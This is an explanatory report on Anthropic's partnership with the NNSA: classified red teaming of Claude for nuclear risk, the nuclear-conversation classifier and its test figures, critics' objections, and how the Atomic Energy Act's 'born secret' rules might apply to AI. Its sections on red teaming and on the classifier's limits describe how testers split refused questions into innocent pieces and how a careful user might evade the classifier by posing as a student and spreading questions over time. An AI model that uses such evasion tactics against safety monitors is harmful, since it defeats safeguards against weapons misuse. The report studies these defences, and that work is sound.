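# Anthropic's partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear knowledge in AI models

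## How did the partnership begin, and why did the testing have to be classified?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and works to keep other states and groups from acquiring such weapons. In 2024 NNSA began testing Claude models on classified computers to find out whether the models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon or a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier they had built together, an AI system that flags worrying nuclear conversations.

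The partnership grew out of an old problem in nuclear policy. As Anthropic said in its August 2025 announcement, the same physics underlies power reactors and weapons. A model has to know nuclear physics to be useful to engineering students, reactor operators and hospital physicists, but one that knows a lot might also help someone trying to build a weapon. The people best able to tell where coursework ends and weapons help begins mostly work for governments.

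NNSA used red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. With a language model, this is mostly done through conversation. An expert poses as someone with bad intentions, rewords questions the model refuses, breaks forbidden questions into innocent-looking pieces, and judges how much the answers would have helped such a person.

The US government restricts classified information to people who hold a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and who need the information for their work. There are three levels of classification: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret covers material whose release could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Nuclear weapons information also has a separate legal category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act.

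### Who can grade the answers?

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a tester who asks Claude a hard question about nuclear weapons can't judge the answer by how confident it sounds. A wrong answer may be harmless, but a correct one may be a state secret, and only someone who knows the secret can tell the difference. Company staff without clearances can check answers against textbooks and declassified reports, but that only shows whether the model knows what is already public, which is less worrying.

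NNSA's specialists have classified knowledge that they are not free to share, and they can reveal it without handing over a document. If an official marks a model's answer correct, that confirms the secret. If the official asks Anthropic to block one answer but not another, the company learns which one matters. The questions also reveal something, because an expert who knows where the hard steps lie will ask about them, and questions typed into an ordinary Claude account would travel to commercial servers. NNSA therefore could not test the model properly through such an account. A copy of the model had to go to the agency, on a network where cleared staff could ask anything, compare the output with what they knew, and keep the transcript.

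OpenAI's 2024 tests of its reasoning model o1 show how far a developer can get without such an arrangement. OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters, screened them for industry and government experience, and gave them a version of the model without safety refusals. They held 42 conversations with it and rated each on OpenAI's risk scale, which runs from Low to Critical. In the end, 32 were rated Low and 10 Medium. Four had at first seemed High, but additional experts lowered those ratings on review. OpenAI also ran 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a harder set on expert and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely written down. It concluded that the release version of o1, which refused all the Medium and High prompts, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon.

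In o1's system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, "which limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process". It added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

That caveat makes the ratings much less reassuring. A Low rating means that the expert saw nothing dangerous in the conversation, judging by what can be discussed openly. A specialist who had worked in government might have recognized more, but could hardly have recorded it on an unclassified score sheet.

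The section on tracked capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has headings for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists radiological and nuclear risks among those the company assesses and mitigates. Access to classified machines is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024. NNSA (2025) announced in August of that year that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. The stated purpose was to speed up national security research, not to check what the models might reveal to the public.

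### From Claude 3 Sonnet to the classifier

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the arrangement public in November 2024. NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized of the three Claude 3 models Anthropic released that March, since April. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which already ran cloud regions for Top Secret government work. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a Top Secret environment before.

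By the time of the announcement, NNSA was testing a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. That pilot was to run through February 2025. Late that month, in a post about a Department of Energy event for scientists, Anthropic said the classified work aimed to determine how language models "may contribute to or help to address" nuclear security risks. The stated aim therefore included finding uses for the models as well as dangers. The event was separate from the classified work, and laboratory scientists there tried the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet on research problems.

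Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. Its post of early 2025 gives April 2024, as does Axios. Its August 2025 announcement says "last April", which must also mean 2024, because the same text mentions a year of red teaming before the work on countermeasures. But its system cards of May 2025 and February 2026 date the "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and put a model onto the classified network in April. The early 2025 post supports this, since it ties April specifically to the evaluation in a Top Secret environment, and so does the release of Claude 3 in March. However, Anthropic does not say this in any of these documents, and the August 2025 wording (in April "we partnered") fits it badly.

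About a year of red teaming led NNSA and Anthropic to start developing safeguards together, which puts the start of that work in the spring of 2025. The classifier came out of this work.

### The order of October 2024

The partnership predates the White House order on such testing, which came out three weeks before the Axios story. NNSA had been testing Claude for about six months when Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, told the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, to build a standing capability for these tests.

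Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024. It split the testing of AI models between agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a body within the Department of Commerce with which Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements that August, would lead on unclassified safety testing, with nuclear risk expressly left out. That went to the Department of Energy. Within 120 days, NNSA was to "seek to develop" the ability to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create nuclear or radiological risks or make them worse. The specification was fairly detailed:

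- computing infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified threat information;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates, and an interface for human red teamers;
- the technical and legal means to move government, open-weight and proprietary models into these facilities quickly and securely. (Open-weight models are those whose inner parameters anyone can download.)

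The department was to complete its first evaluations within 180 days, taking no more than 30 days after NNSA received a model at the right classification level. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that might bring out abilities the ordinary version does not display. Within 270 days, and every year after that, it was to send the president an assessment with a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a judgment on whether the testing methods were good enough.

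*DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a Department of Energy press statement from the following day, described NNSA's role as leading these tests for the whole US government. Officials could not require a company to submit its model, however, because Biden's text describes the classified testing as voluntary.

Counting from October 24, the deadlines fell on February 21, April 22 and July 21, 2025, all after Donald Trump had taken office. It is unclear whether the memorandum's nuclear section still stands, because there is no plain public record of its repeal or confirmation. Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI from 2023. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, pointed out that the Republican platform promised to revoke the executive order, and Trump did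 so on his first day. That did not by itself cancel the memorandum. In December 2024, Liang thought some parts of Biden's framework might survive, citing support in both parties for the AI Safety Institute. Any annual assessments the department wrote went to the president, not the public.

This matters little to Anthropic, because its arrangement with NNSA began by agreement before the order, and Anthropic still described it as current a year into the Trump administration. The order would matter more to a developer that wants such an agreement but has none, since it obliges NNSA to keep the facilities, staff and legal paperwork ready for other companies' models.

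### What came out

In November 2024 Anthropic declined to disclose the pilot's findings because the testing was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, described a "national security imperative" to test whether AI output could pose nuclear or radiological risks, but did not say what the tests had found.

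Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, covers nuclear and radiological risk in one five-sentence paragraph, which ends by praising the partnership. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own; NNSA evaluates the models. Anthropic does not publish the results, but they inform the safeguards that the two develop together. To protect sensitive information, NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic".

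The public does not see the results, and even Anthropic sees only a summary of them.

The same card gives more detail about biological weapons. Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had set fivefold as the level that would create significant additional risk. Readers can question this evidence because the groups were small and a written plan is a long way from a weapon. They can't assess the nuclear testing in the same way, because Anthropic gave no score, threshold or number of testers. It also did not state that NNSA had tested Claude Opus 4 in particular before its release.

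Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which protections a model needs, sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, and the evidence it gave concerned biological weapons. To judge the nuclear risk, Anthropic relies on its partners, which in practice means accepting NNSA's summary of its findings without seeing the transcripts.

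Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic repeated the paragraph almost word for word in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. That was the month the company and the federal government fell out. The biological pages had changed a good deal since the earlier card. Anthropic now wrote that its automated biology tests were largely too easy for the results to rule out the next level of danger, and that its margin for future models was narrowing. The two cards containing the paragraph don't show whether Claude had made similar progress on nuclear questions. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from February 2026, the evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk have only biological headings.

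No findings from the classified tests have been published. The closest public evidence is that, after a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA decided a detector for nuclear conversations was worth building. NNSA may have seen something worrying in the transcripts, or both sides may have wanted the safeguard in place before a more capable model arrived, and the public record is consistent with either explanation.

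## How was the nuclear classifier built, and how well does it work?

NNSA's specialists condensed a year of red teaming into a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA shared this list with Anthropic instead of the red-teaming transcripts. The list is controlled, so recipients have to protect it, but it is not classified. Anthropic's engineers could therefore work with it directly, which they could not have done with the test results.

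Two of Anthropic's teams, Policy and Safeguards, turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic compared it to an email spam filter because it reads a conversation and labels it concerning or benign. The company has not described the classifier's internal design. It has said more about its classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how they are built. Staff sort possible uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be acceptable but are close to dangerous ones. They generate artificial examples of all three, then train language models to tell the three groups apart. A list of nuclear indicators would fit that process well, though Anthropic has not said that it built the nuclear classifier this way.

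### Checking the labels without sharing secrets

The next step, checking the labels, was difficult because neither Anthropic nor NNSA could show the other its best evidence. Having NNSA's experts review real Claude conversations would have given a national security agency the private chats of people who had done nothing wrong. NNSA could not share classified examples of what a weapons designer would ask.

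Anthropic and NNSA settled on synthetic prompts, which are conversations written to test the classifier. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some meant to be concerning and others benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) that the set contained more than 300 prompts and that, to protect privacy, the company had generated them rather than use real conversations.

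Marking questions rather than answers also avoids much of the problem that made the red teaming classified. Unlike marking an answer as correct, marking a question as concerning indicates only that someone asking it may intend harm. A question can be concerning whether or not Claude knows the answer. Anthropic still learns a little from each correction about which questions NNSA considers concerning, but in writing the list, NNSA had already decided how much it was willing to reveal.

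This limits the classifier to screening for what NNSA was able to write down at that level. If the surest sign of a serious weapons effort is secret, it presumably isn't on the list.

### What the test figures mean

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The classifier labeled 5.2% of the concerning prompts, about one in nineteen, as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because the first version of the story described these misses as false alarms.

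Most headlines used the 96% accuracy figure, which is the least useful of the three numbers because it depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, the classifier would have scored 97.4%. On real traffic, where almost everything is benign, a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the split can be estimated from the three percentages. Since there were no false alarms, every wrong label was a missed concerning prompt. Wrong labels made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so the concerning prompts must have been 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the set. Roughly 80 of 300 prompts would then be benign. A set of 316 prompts, with 231 concerning and 12 of those missed, would give exactly the published percentages.

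The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, which is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 3.7% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 3.7%, the classifier would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 prompts (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). It could therefore still wrongly flag one benign conversation in thirty. The detection rate is better supported because there were more concerning prompts, but with 12 misses in 231, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

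A few percent matters a lot when concerning conversations are rare. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how rare they are, but if, hypothetically, 100 in a million conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, and the false alarms would come from the other 999,900.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of flags that are real |
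|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

At the top rate, a reviewer would read nearly 400 flagged conversations for each real one. At 0.1%, the reviewer would read about twelve, which a small team could manage. The published test results are consistent with both rates. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000, which is more than NNSA's specialists will check by hand.

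The classifier's real false positive rate may be far lower than 3.7%, which is the worst case that the test leaves open. Even so, "zero false positives" is much weaker evidence than it sounds, and 80 prompts are too few to support Anthropic's conclusion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

A second reason for caution is that NNSA's indicators shaped the classifier and NNSA's examples shaped the test, a problem that more prompts of the same kind would not fix. If nobody at NNSA thought of a line of questioning, or could write it down, the classifier could miss it every time and its score would not change. Anthropic also refined the classifier in cycles, using NNSA's feedback on the test prompts, and has not said whether the final figures come from fresh prompts. If they don't, they somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. The 94.8%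 is best read as a measure of how well the classifier learned NNSA's list. It is harder to measure how many real bomb-makers the classifier would catch, because they would presumably try to look like students.

Such a person would probably also spread their questions out over time. In its report on the biological safeguards, Anthropic wrote that its experts expected most of the help a model could give with weapons to come through long processes and repeated interactions. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time may classify every question as harmless, even when an expert reading them all together would recognize a weapons project.

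### On real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards.

Anthropic described the classifier as something that monitors and flags conversations, but some of the coverage suggested that it blocks them. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a tool that could block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors", although reactors are among the subjects that the indicators are supposed to let through. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* also implied blocking in its headline.

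Anthropic runs some classifiers that scan a conversation as it happens and stop the model from answering. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons, although the company was considering extending them to other threats. It also runs offline monitors, which examine conversations afterwards. These can use more time and computing power on each conversation, so they are more accurate, but they run too late to stop any particular answer. Anthropic said that the nuclear classifier could identify concerning queries in real time, but the use it reported was monitoring. A false positive rate that would be tolerable for monitoring might be unacceptable for blocking, because a false alarm would deny a nuclear engineering student an answer instead of just taking up a reviewer's time.

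The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but they were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Anthropic found the mistake through hierarchical summarization, its method of reviewing many flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment can look odd on its own, but less so when hundreds of people ask about it in the same week and mention the same headlines.

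If a second stage like this cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms, the 37,000 would fall to 370, which a few people could read. But it might also clear some of the real cases, particularly a careful user who asks questions during a crisis, when many other people are asking them too. Anthropic has not said how often the second stage errs in either direction. The episode also shows a weakness in the 3.7% calculation, which assumes that each benign conversation is independent of the others. In practice false alarms come in bursts, and a set of prompts written in a quiet month won't include the kind of conversations that cause the next burst.

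As evidence that the classifier catches what it should, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from some of the company's own red teamers. They were running routine tests on Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was on. This is better than a test in which everyone knows what is being measured, because the testers were not tailoring their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than prompts written to seem harmless.

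In the short post that accompanied the technical account, Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company wrote that early data suggested the classifier "works well with real Claude conversations". It does not appear to have published newer figures since, and it has not described a case in which the classifier caught a real user seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the omission doesn't prove that nothing happened. It is equally consistent with nobody trying, with the classifier missing those who did, or with Anthropic deciding not to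 disclose them.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to keep its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is not public whether those analysts work with this classifier or a successor.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the whole exercise is security theater, or protection for show. Matthew Gault (2025) reported her argument for WIRED in *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that what a language model can reveal depends on its training data. If Claude never saw nuclear secrets, NNSA would get nothing dangerous out of it even with poor questions, so that result would not show that the testing was thorough. Indicators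 based on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would, in her view, be a poor foundation for a safeguard.

On the evidence, she has a point. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found something that was there, and NNSA has published nothing that would let an outsider judge this. It could have run the obvious control, giving a model sensitive material on a classified machine and seeing whether the same prompts bring it out, but it has not said that it did.

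The argument is weaker against the classifier itself, because the indicators could have come from NNSA's specialists rather than from Claude's answers. The specialists know which questions matter because they know how weapons work, and they would know this even if Claude had answered every question with nonsense. Anthropic said that the red teaming informed the list, so the specialists may also have drawn on their own knowledge. A classifier of this kind also looks for signs of the user's intent, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is worth noticing even if the chatbot can't help.

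An Anthropic spokesperson told Gault that much of the company's safety work is building systems in advance for risks that may come later, and that the classifier is an example. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the classifier is pointless, but it does not address whether the indicators are any good.

Khlaaf also told Gault that AI models were known for failing at basic mathematics, which would make them poor weapons designers. This was already out of date in October 2025 and is plainly wrong now. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports better novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, and during 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A weapon still requires materials and engineering that mathematical ability can't supply. But the progress weakens her main premise. If a model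 can work out results that nobody had written down, the absence of secrets from its training data is less reassuring than it was, because the model might reconstruct some of them from public physics.

This strengthens one part of her criticism. NNSA drew up its indicators after a year of work with models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those models' abilities and limits influenced the list, it may lack indicators for tasks where a 2026 model would be useful and a 2024 model was not. NNSA and Anthropic said that they were continuing the evaluations, so they may well have updated the list, though neither has announced an update.

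Khlaaf also argued more broadly, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm its products can do now. Misuse of Claude for fraud and malware is well documented, while the only publicly documented nuclear misuse so far has been simulated by Anthropic's own staff. Still, a classifier that runs on part of the traffic is a modest precaution against a very bad outcome, and it is hard to see how going without it would have helped prevent fraud.

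### Who is the classifier supposed to stop?

Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, did not dismiss the work, but told Gault he wanted Anthropic to spell out the risk model: who it expects to misuse Claude, for what, and how Claude's help would change the outcome.

The request matters because the test figures depend on what counts as "concerning", which has no fixed meaning without a threat model. A malicious amateur asks crude questions that a filter can catch easily, and is very unlikely to succeed. A government program employs trained physicists, whose questions look like those of any other trained physicist. A 94.8% detection rate for amateurs would be little evidence of how well the classifier detects state programs. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the threat model, since catching a state program would justify reviewing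 many harmless conversations.

Anthropic said in its May 2025 report that it was withholding the details of its threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to avoid encouraging attempts. Withholding the details is fair, but Anthropic has since published outlines of its chemical and biological threat models without apparent harm. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* describes one threat from individuals or small groups with limited resources and another from better-funded teams with expert backing, and rates the danger from each. A similar paragraph on nuclear weapons would meet most of Stephenson's request.

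Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. It replaced the old joint threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it also has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic did not explain the change and guessed that it may now consider nuclear and radiological risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.

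The criteria in the Risk Report make that guess plausible. Anthropic says it gives priority to threats that are both very damaging and likely, where AI clearly adds to the danger and history does not suggest that such attacks are rare. A nuclear explosion in a city would be about as damaging as anything on the list. But no group outside a government has ever built a nuclear weapon, and the main obstacle is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, which Claude can't provide. If that is the reasoning, it would be worth publishing, because it amounts to a risk model in which the classifier guards against an improbable attack and a modest effort is enough.

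Anthropic still covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy a California law on frontier AI. The industry is still working on the question that Stephenson asked. Anthropic and other large AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists a shared understanding of threat models among its aims. Its example of misuse is an attack on a facility that processes nuclear or radiological material, which requires no weapon design. NNSA's indicators, as Anthropic described them, are meant to identify weapons development, and a person planning such an attack might never discuss weapons development.

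## How far does the partnership resemble the Atomic Energy Act's control of nuclear information?

NNSA's risk indicators are meant to separate weapons work from ordinary nuclear science, and Congress tried to draw much the same line after the Second World War. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. The boundary was hard to find, and one witness told the Senate that science and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion" (Quist, 2002, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*). Congress dropped the distinction, and the law it passed in 1946 controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

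### What the Act controls

The Act's name for this information is Restricted Data. Under the version that Congress passed in 1954, which is still in force, it means all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Data that the government has declassified or moved to another category no longer counts.

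The 1946 definition was nearly the same, although it did not mention design. The more important change in 1954 was to the rule on what the government could release. Under the first Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear program, could publish data only if doing so would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, so it allowed the commission to release anything that posed no "undue risk". Officials could now accept a small risk to help industry or public understanding, and they later declassified a great deal.

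The Department of Energy has since taken over this job. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (2019) requires it to keep reviewing which data it can release. The Department of Defense must agree before data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons is released, and the president settles any disagreement. Leaked data is not automatically declassified.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, disclosing Restricted Data is a crime only if the person disclosing it intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. The maximum penalty is life in prison if the person has that intent, and ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine if the person only has "reason to believe."

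### Born secret

Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides that it needs protection. By contrast, anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is in that category from the moment it exists, and only an official decision can take it out. Quist calls it "born classified", though "born secret" is more common. This applies whether the author works in a weapons laboratory, at a company or at home. The Act does not stop people from working out Restricted Data, only from passing it on to anyone without authorization. Quist points out that someone could therefore have an idea and then not be allowed to possess it.

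In practice the doctrine is less strict. The department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allow its Director of Classification to classify new information as Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its release would pose an undue risk. The director considers how widely known the information already is, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists, and how the public would benefit from publication. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Until the director decides, though, the information is presumed classified.

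The rules for classifying information are stricter when private parties generate it without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details. According to Quist, the department first used this power in June 2001, to classify a laser process for separating isotopes.

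It is odd that information that is secret from the moment it is created should need a cabinet secretary's signature. One explanation is that the signature confirms a status the information already had. Either way, a private author who has heard nothing from the department is much safer than the phrase "born secret" suggests.

### The student and the magazine

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection, reasoning that if he could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson on how the Act might apply to AI, reports that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. Quist does not mention Phillips's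 case among the disputes over privately generated Restricted Data.

The better-documented case is United States v. Progressive. In 1979, the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer Howard Morland had put together after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was in the public domain, but objected that the article set out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

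Then a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter with essentially the same information. The government dropped its lawsuit, and the injunction ended. Because the case had become moot, no higher court decided whether the judge had been right, and other courts do not have to follow one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Still, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that AI regulation might face, points out that this is the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets.

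One reason for the lack of case law is that people have usually done what the government asked. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the commission's request. Quist counts The Progressive as the only private party the government has taken to court for refusing.

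### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

A language model combines facts from public sources, as Morland did, but on a far larger scale. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's answer explained how to build a nuclear weapon, it could well be an illegal communication of Restricted Data, with a "high chance" of liability even if every piece of it was public. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, could subpoena the developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction before any violation took place.

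They treat open-weight models differently from closed ones such as Claude. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the outputs, so only those might be secret. Once people can download a model, filtering is extremely difficult. If they can also retrieve nuclear secrets from it, then its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or at least those that hold the secrets, might themselves be born secret. The department's definition of classified matter lends some support to this reading, because it covers anything "in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information". If so, a developer could break the law by posting a file whose contents nobody at the company fully understood.

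If the Act applies to AI models, it might also override some state laws. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. They argue that Congress may already have reserved the nuclear part of that subject for the federal government.

Intent is the biggest difficulty for Zhang and Henderson's argument. An AI company is very unlikely to intend to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to show that it had "reason to believe" its model's answers would be used to injure the country. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the companies have supplied this evidence themselves. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 warning that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks from its models in areas that include nuclear weapons. They also think the court in the Progressive case assumed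 that the magazine had reason to believe this about its article once the government had shown that the article could do harm.

That argument is weak because the statute refers to data that "will be utilized" to injure the country, and a general warning about what future models might do is little evidence of how a particular user will use a particular answer. Morland and his editors also knew what they were about to print, while Anthropic does not know in advance what Claude will tell each user.

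A prosecutor's case against a developer would be much stronger if the developer had learned that its model revealed a specific secret and had released the model anyway. Classified testing therefore carries a legal risk for developers, because a prosecutor could later cite a bad result as evidence that the developer had been warned. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics to protect the secrets, but this may also reduce the legal risk.

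Federal contractors face greater legal risk because the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* requires no intent to injure anyone. It applies to current and former government employees and contractors, as well as the contractors' own staff, if they knowingly pass the data to someone unauthorized and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. An AI company that has held a government contract could come under this section, but a prosecutor would still have to explain how the company "knowingly" communicated an answer that no employee had seen.

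Precedent supports Zhang and Henderson less than they suggest. A preliminary injunction against one article is much weaker precedent than a conviction, and Mark and Scher found that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare. Officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly because a public trial can expose more of the secret. When they prosecute, they tend to use the Espionage Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 and accused of passing documents to Israel, faced espionage charges even though the documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

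The requirement for a written decision on private information is another obstacle. A single decision by the Secretary of Energy could cover every chatbot answer containing the same fact, because the rules classify information rather than the documents it appears in. If a model reproduced something from the government's own secret files, the department could say that it had classified the information long ago. The outcome is less clear if a model worked out the same information independently from public physics. The born secret doctrine implies that the information would be Restricted Data at once, while the rule on private information suggests that it would need a written decision first.

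Mark and Scher expect courts to extend the First Amendment's protection of free speech to text that people produce with language models, partly as the user's own speech and partly because readers have a right to receive it. They expect less protection for weights, which they see as instructions to a machine rather than communication between people. Written answers are the more natural target under the Atomic Energy Act, but if Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it easier to justify restrictions on weights.

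An order forbidding an answer in advance would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified Defense Department study. Under that test, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would meet it. Nuclear weapons are the government's best case, because nobody disputes what a bomb can do, and the judge in the Progressive case accepted that publication would cause such damage. But the government would still have to prove that a chatbot's answer made a real difference, which would be hard if a determined reader could assemble the same answer from library sources.

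Mark and Scher mainly ask whether the Act could serve as a model for a new law classifying dangerous AI research. They conclude that it could, but that Congress would have to pass such a law because no agency has the power now. Their summary of the Act quotes only the version of the offense that requires intent, which makes the existing law look narrower than it is.

### The Act and the partnership side by side

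Zhang and Henderson apply the Act to AI models, and Mark and Scher apply its approach to AI research, but neither pair set out to compare the Act with Anthropic's partnership. Zhang and Henderson come closest when they say that "backchannel conversations" with the government might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller ones will need a clear process.

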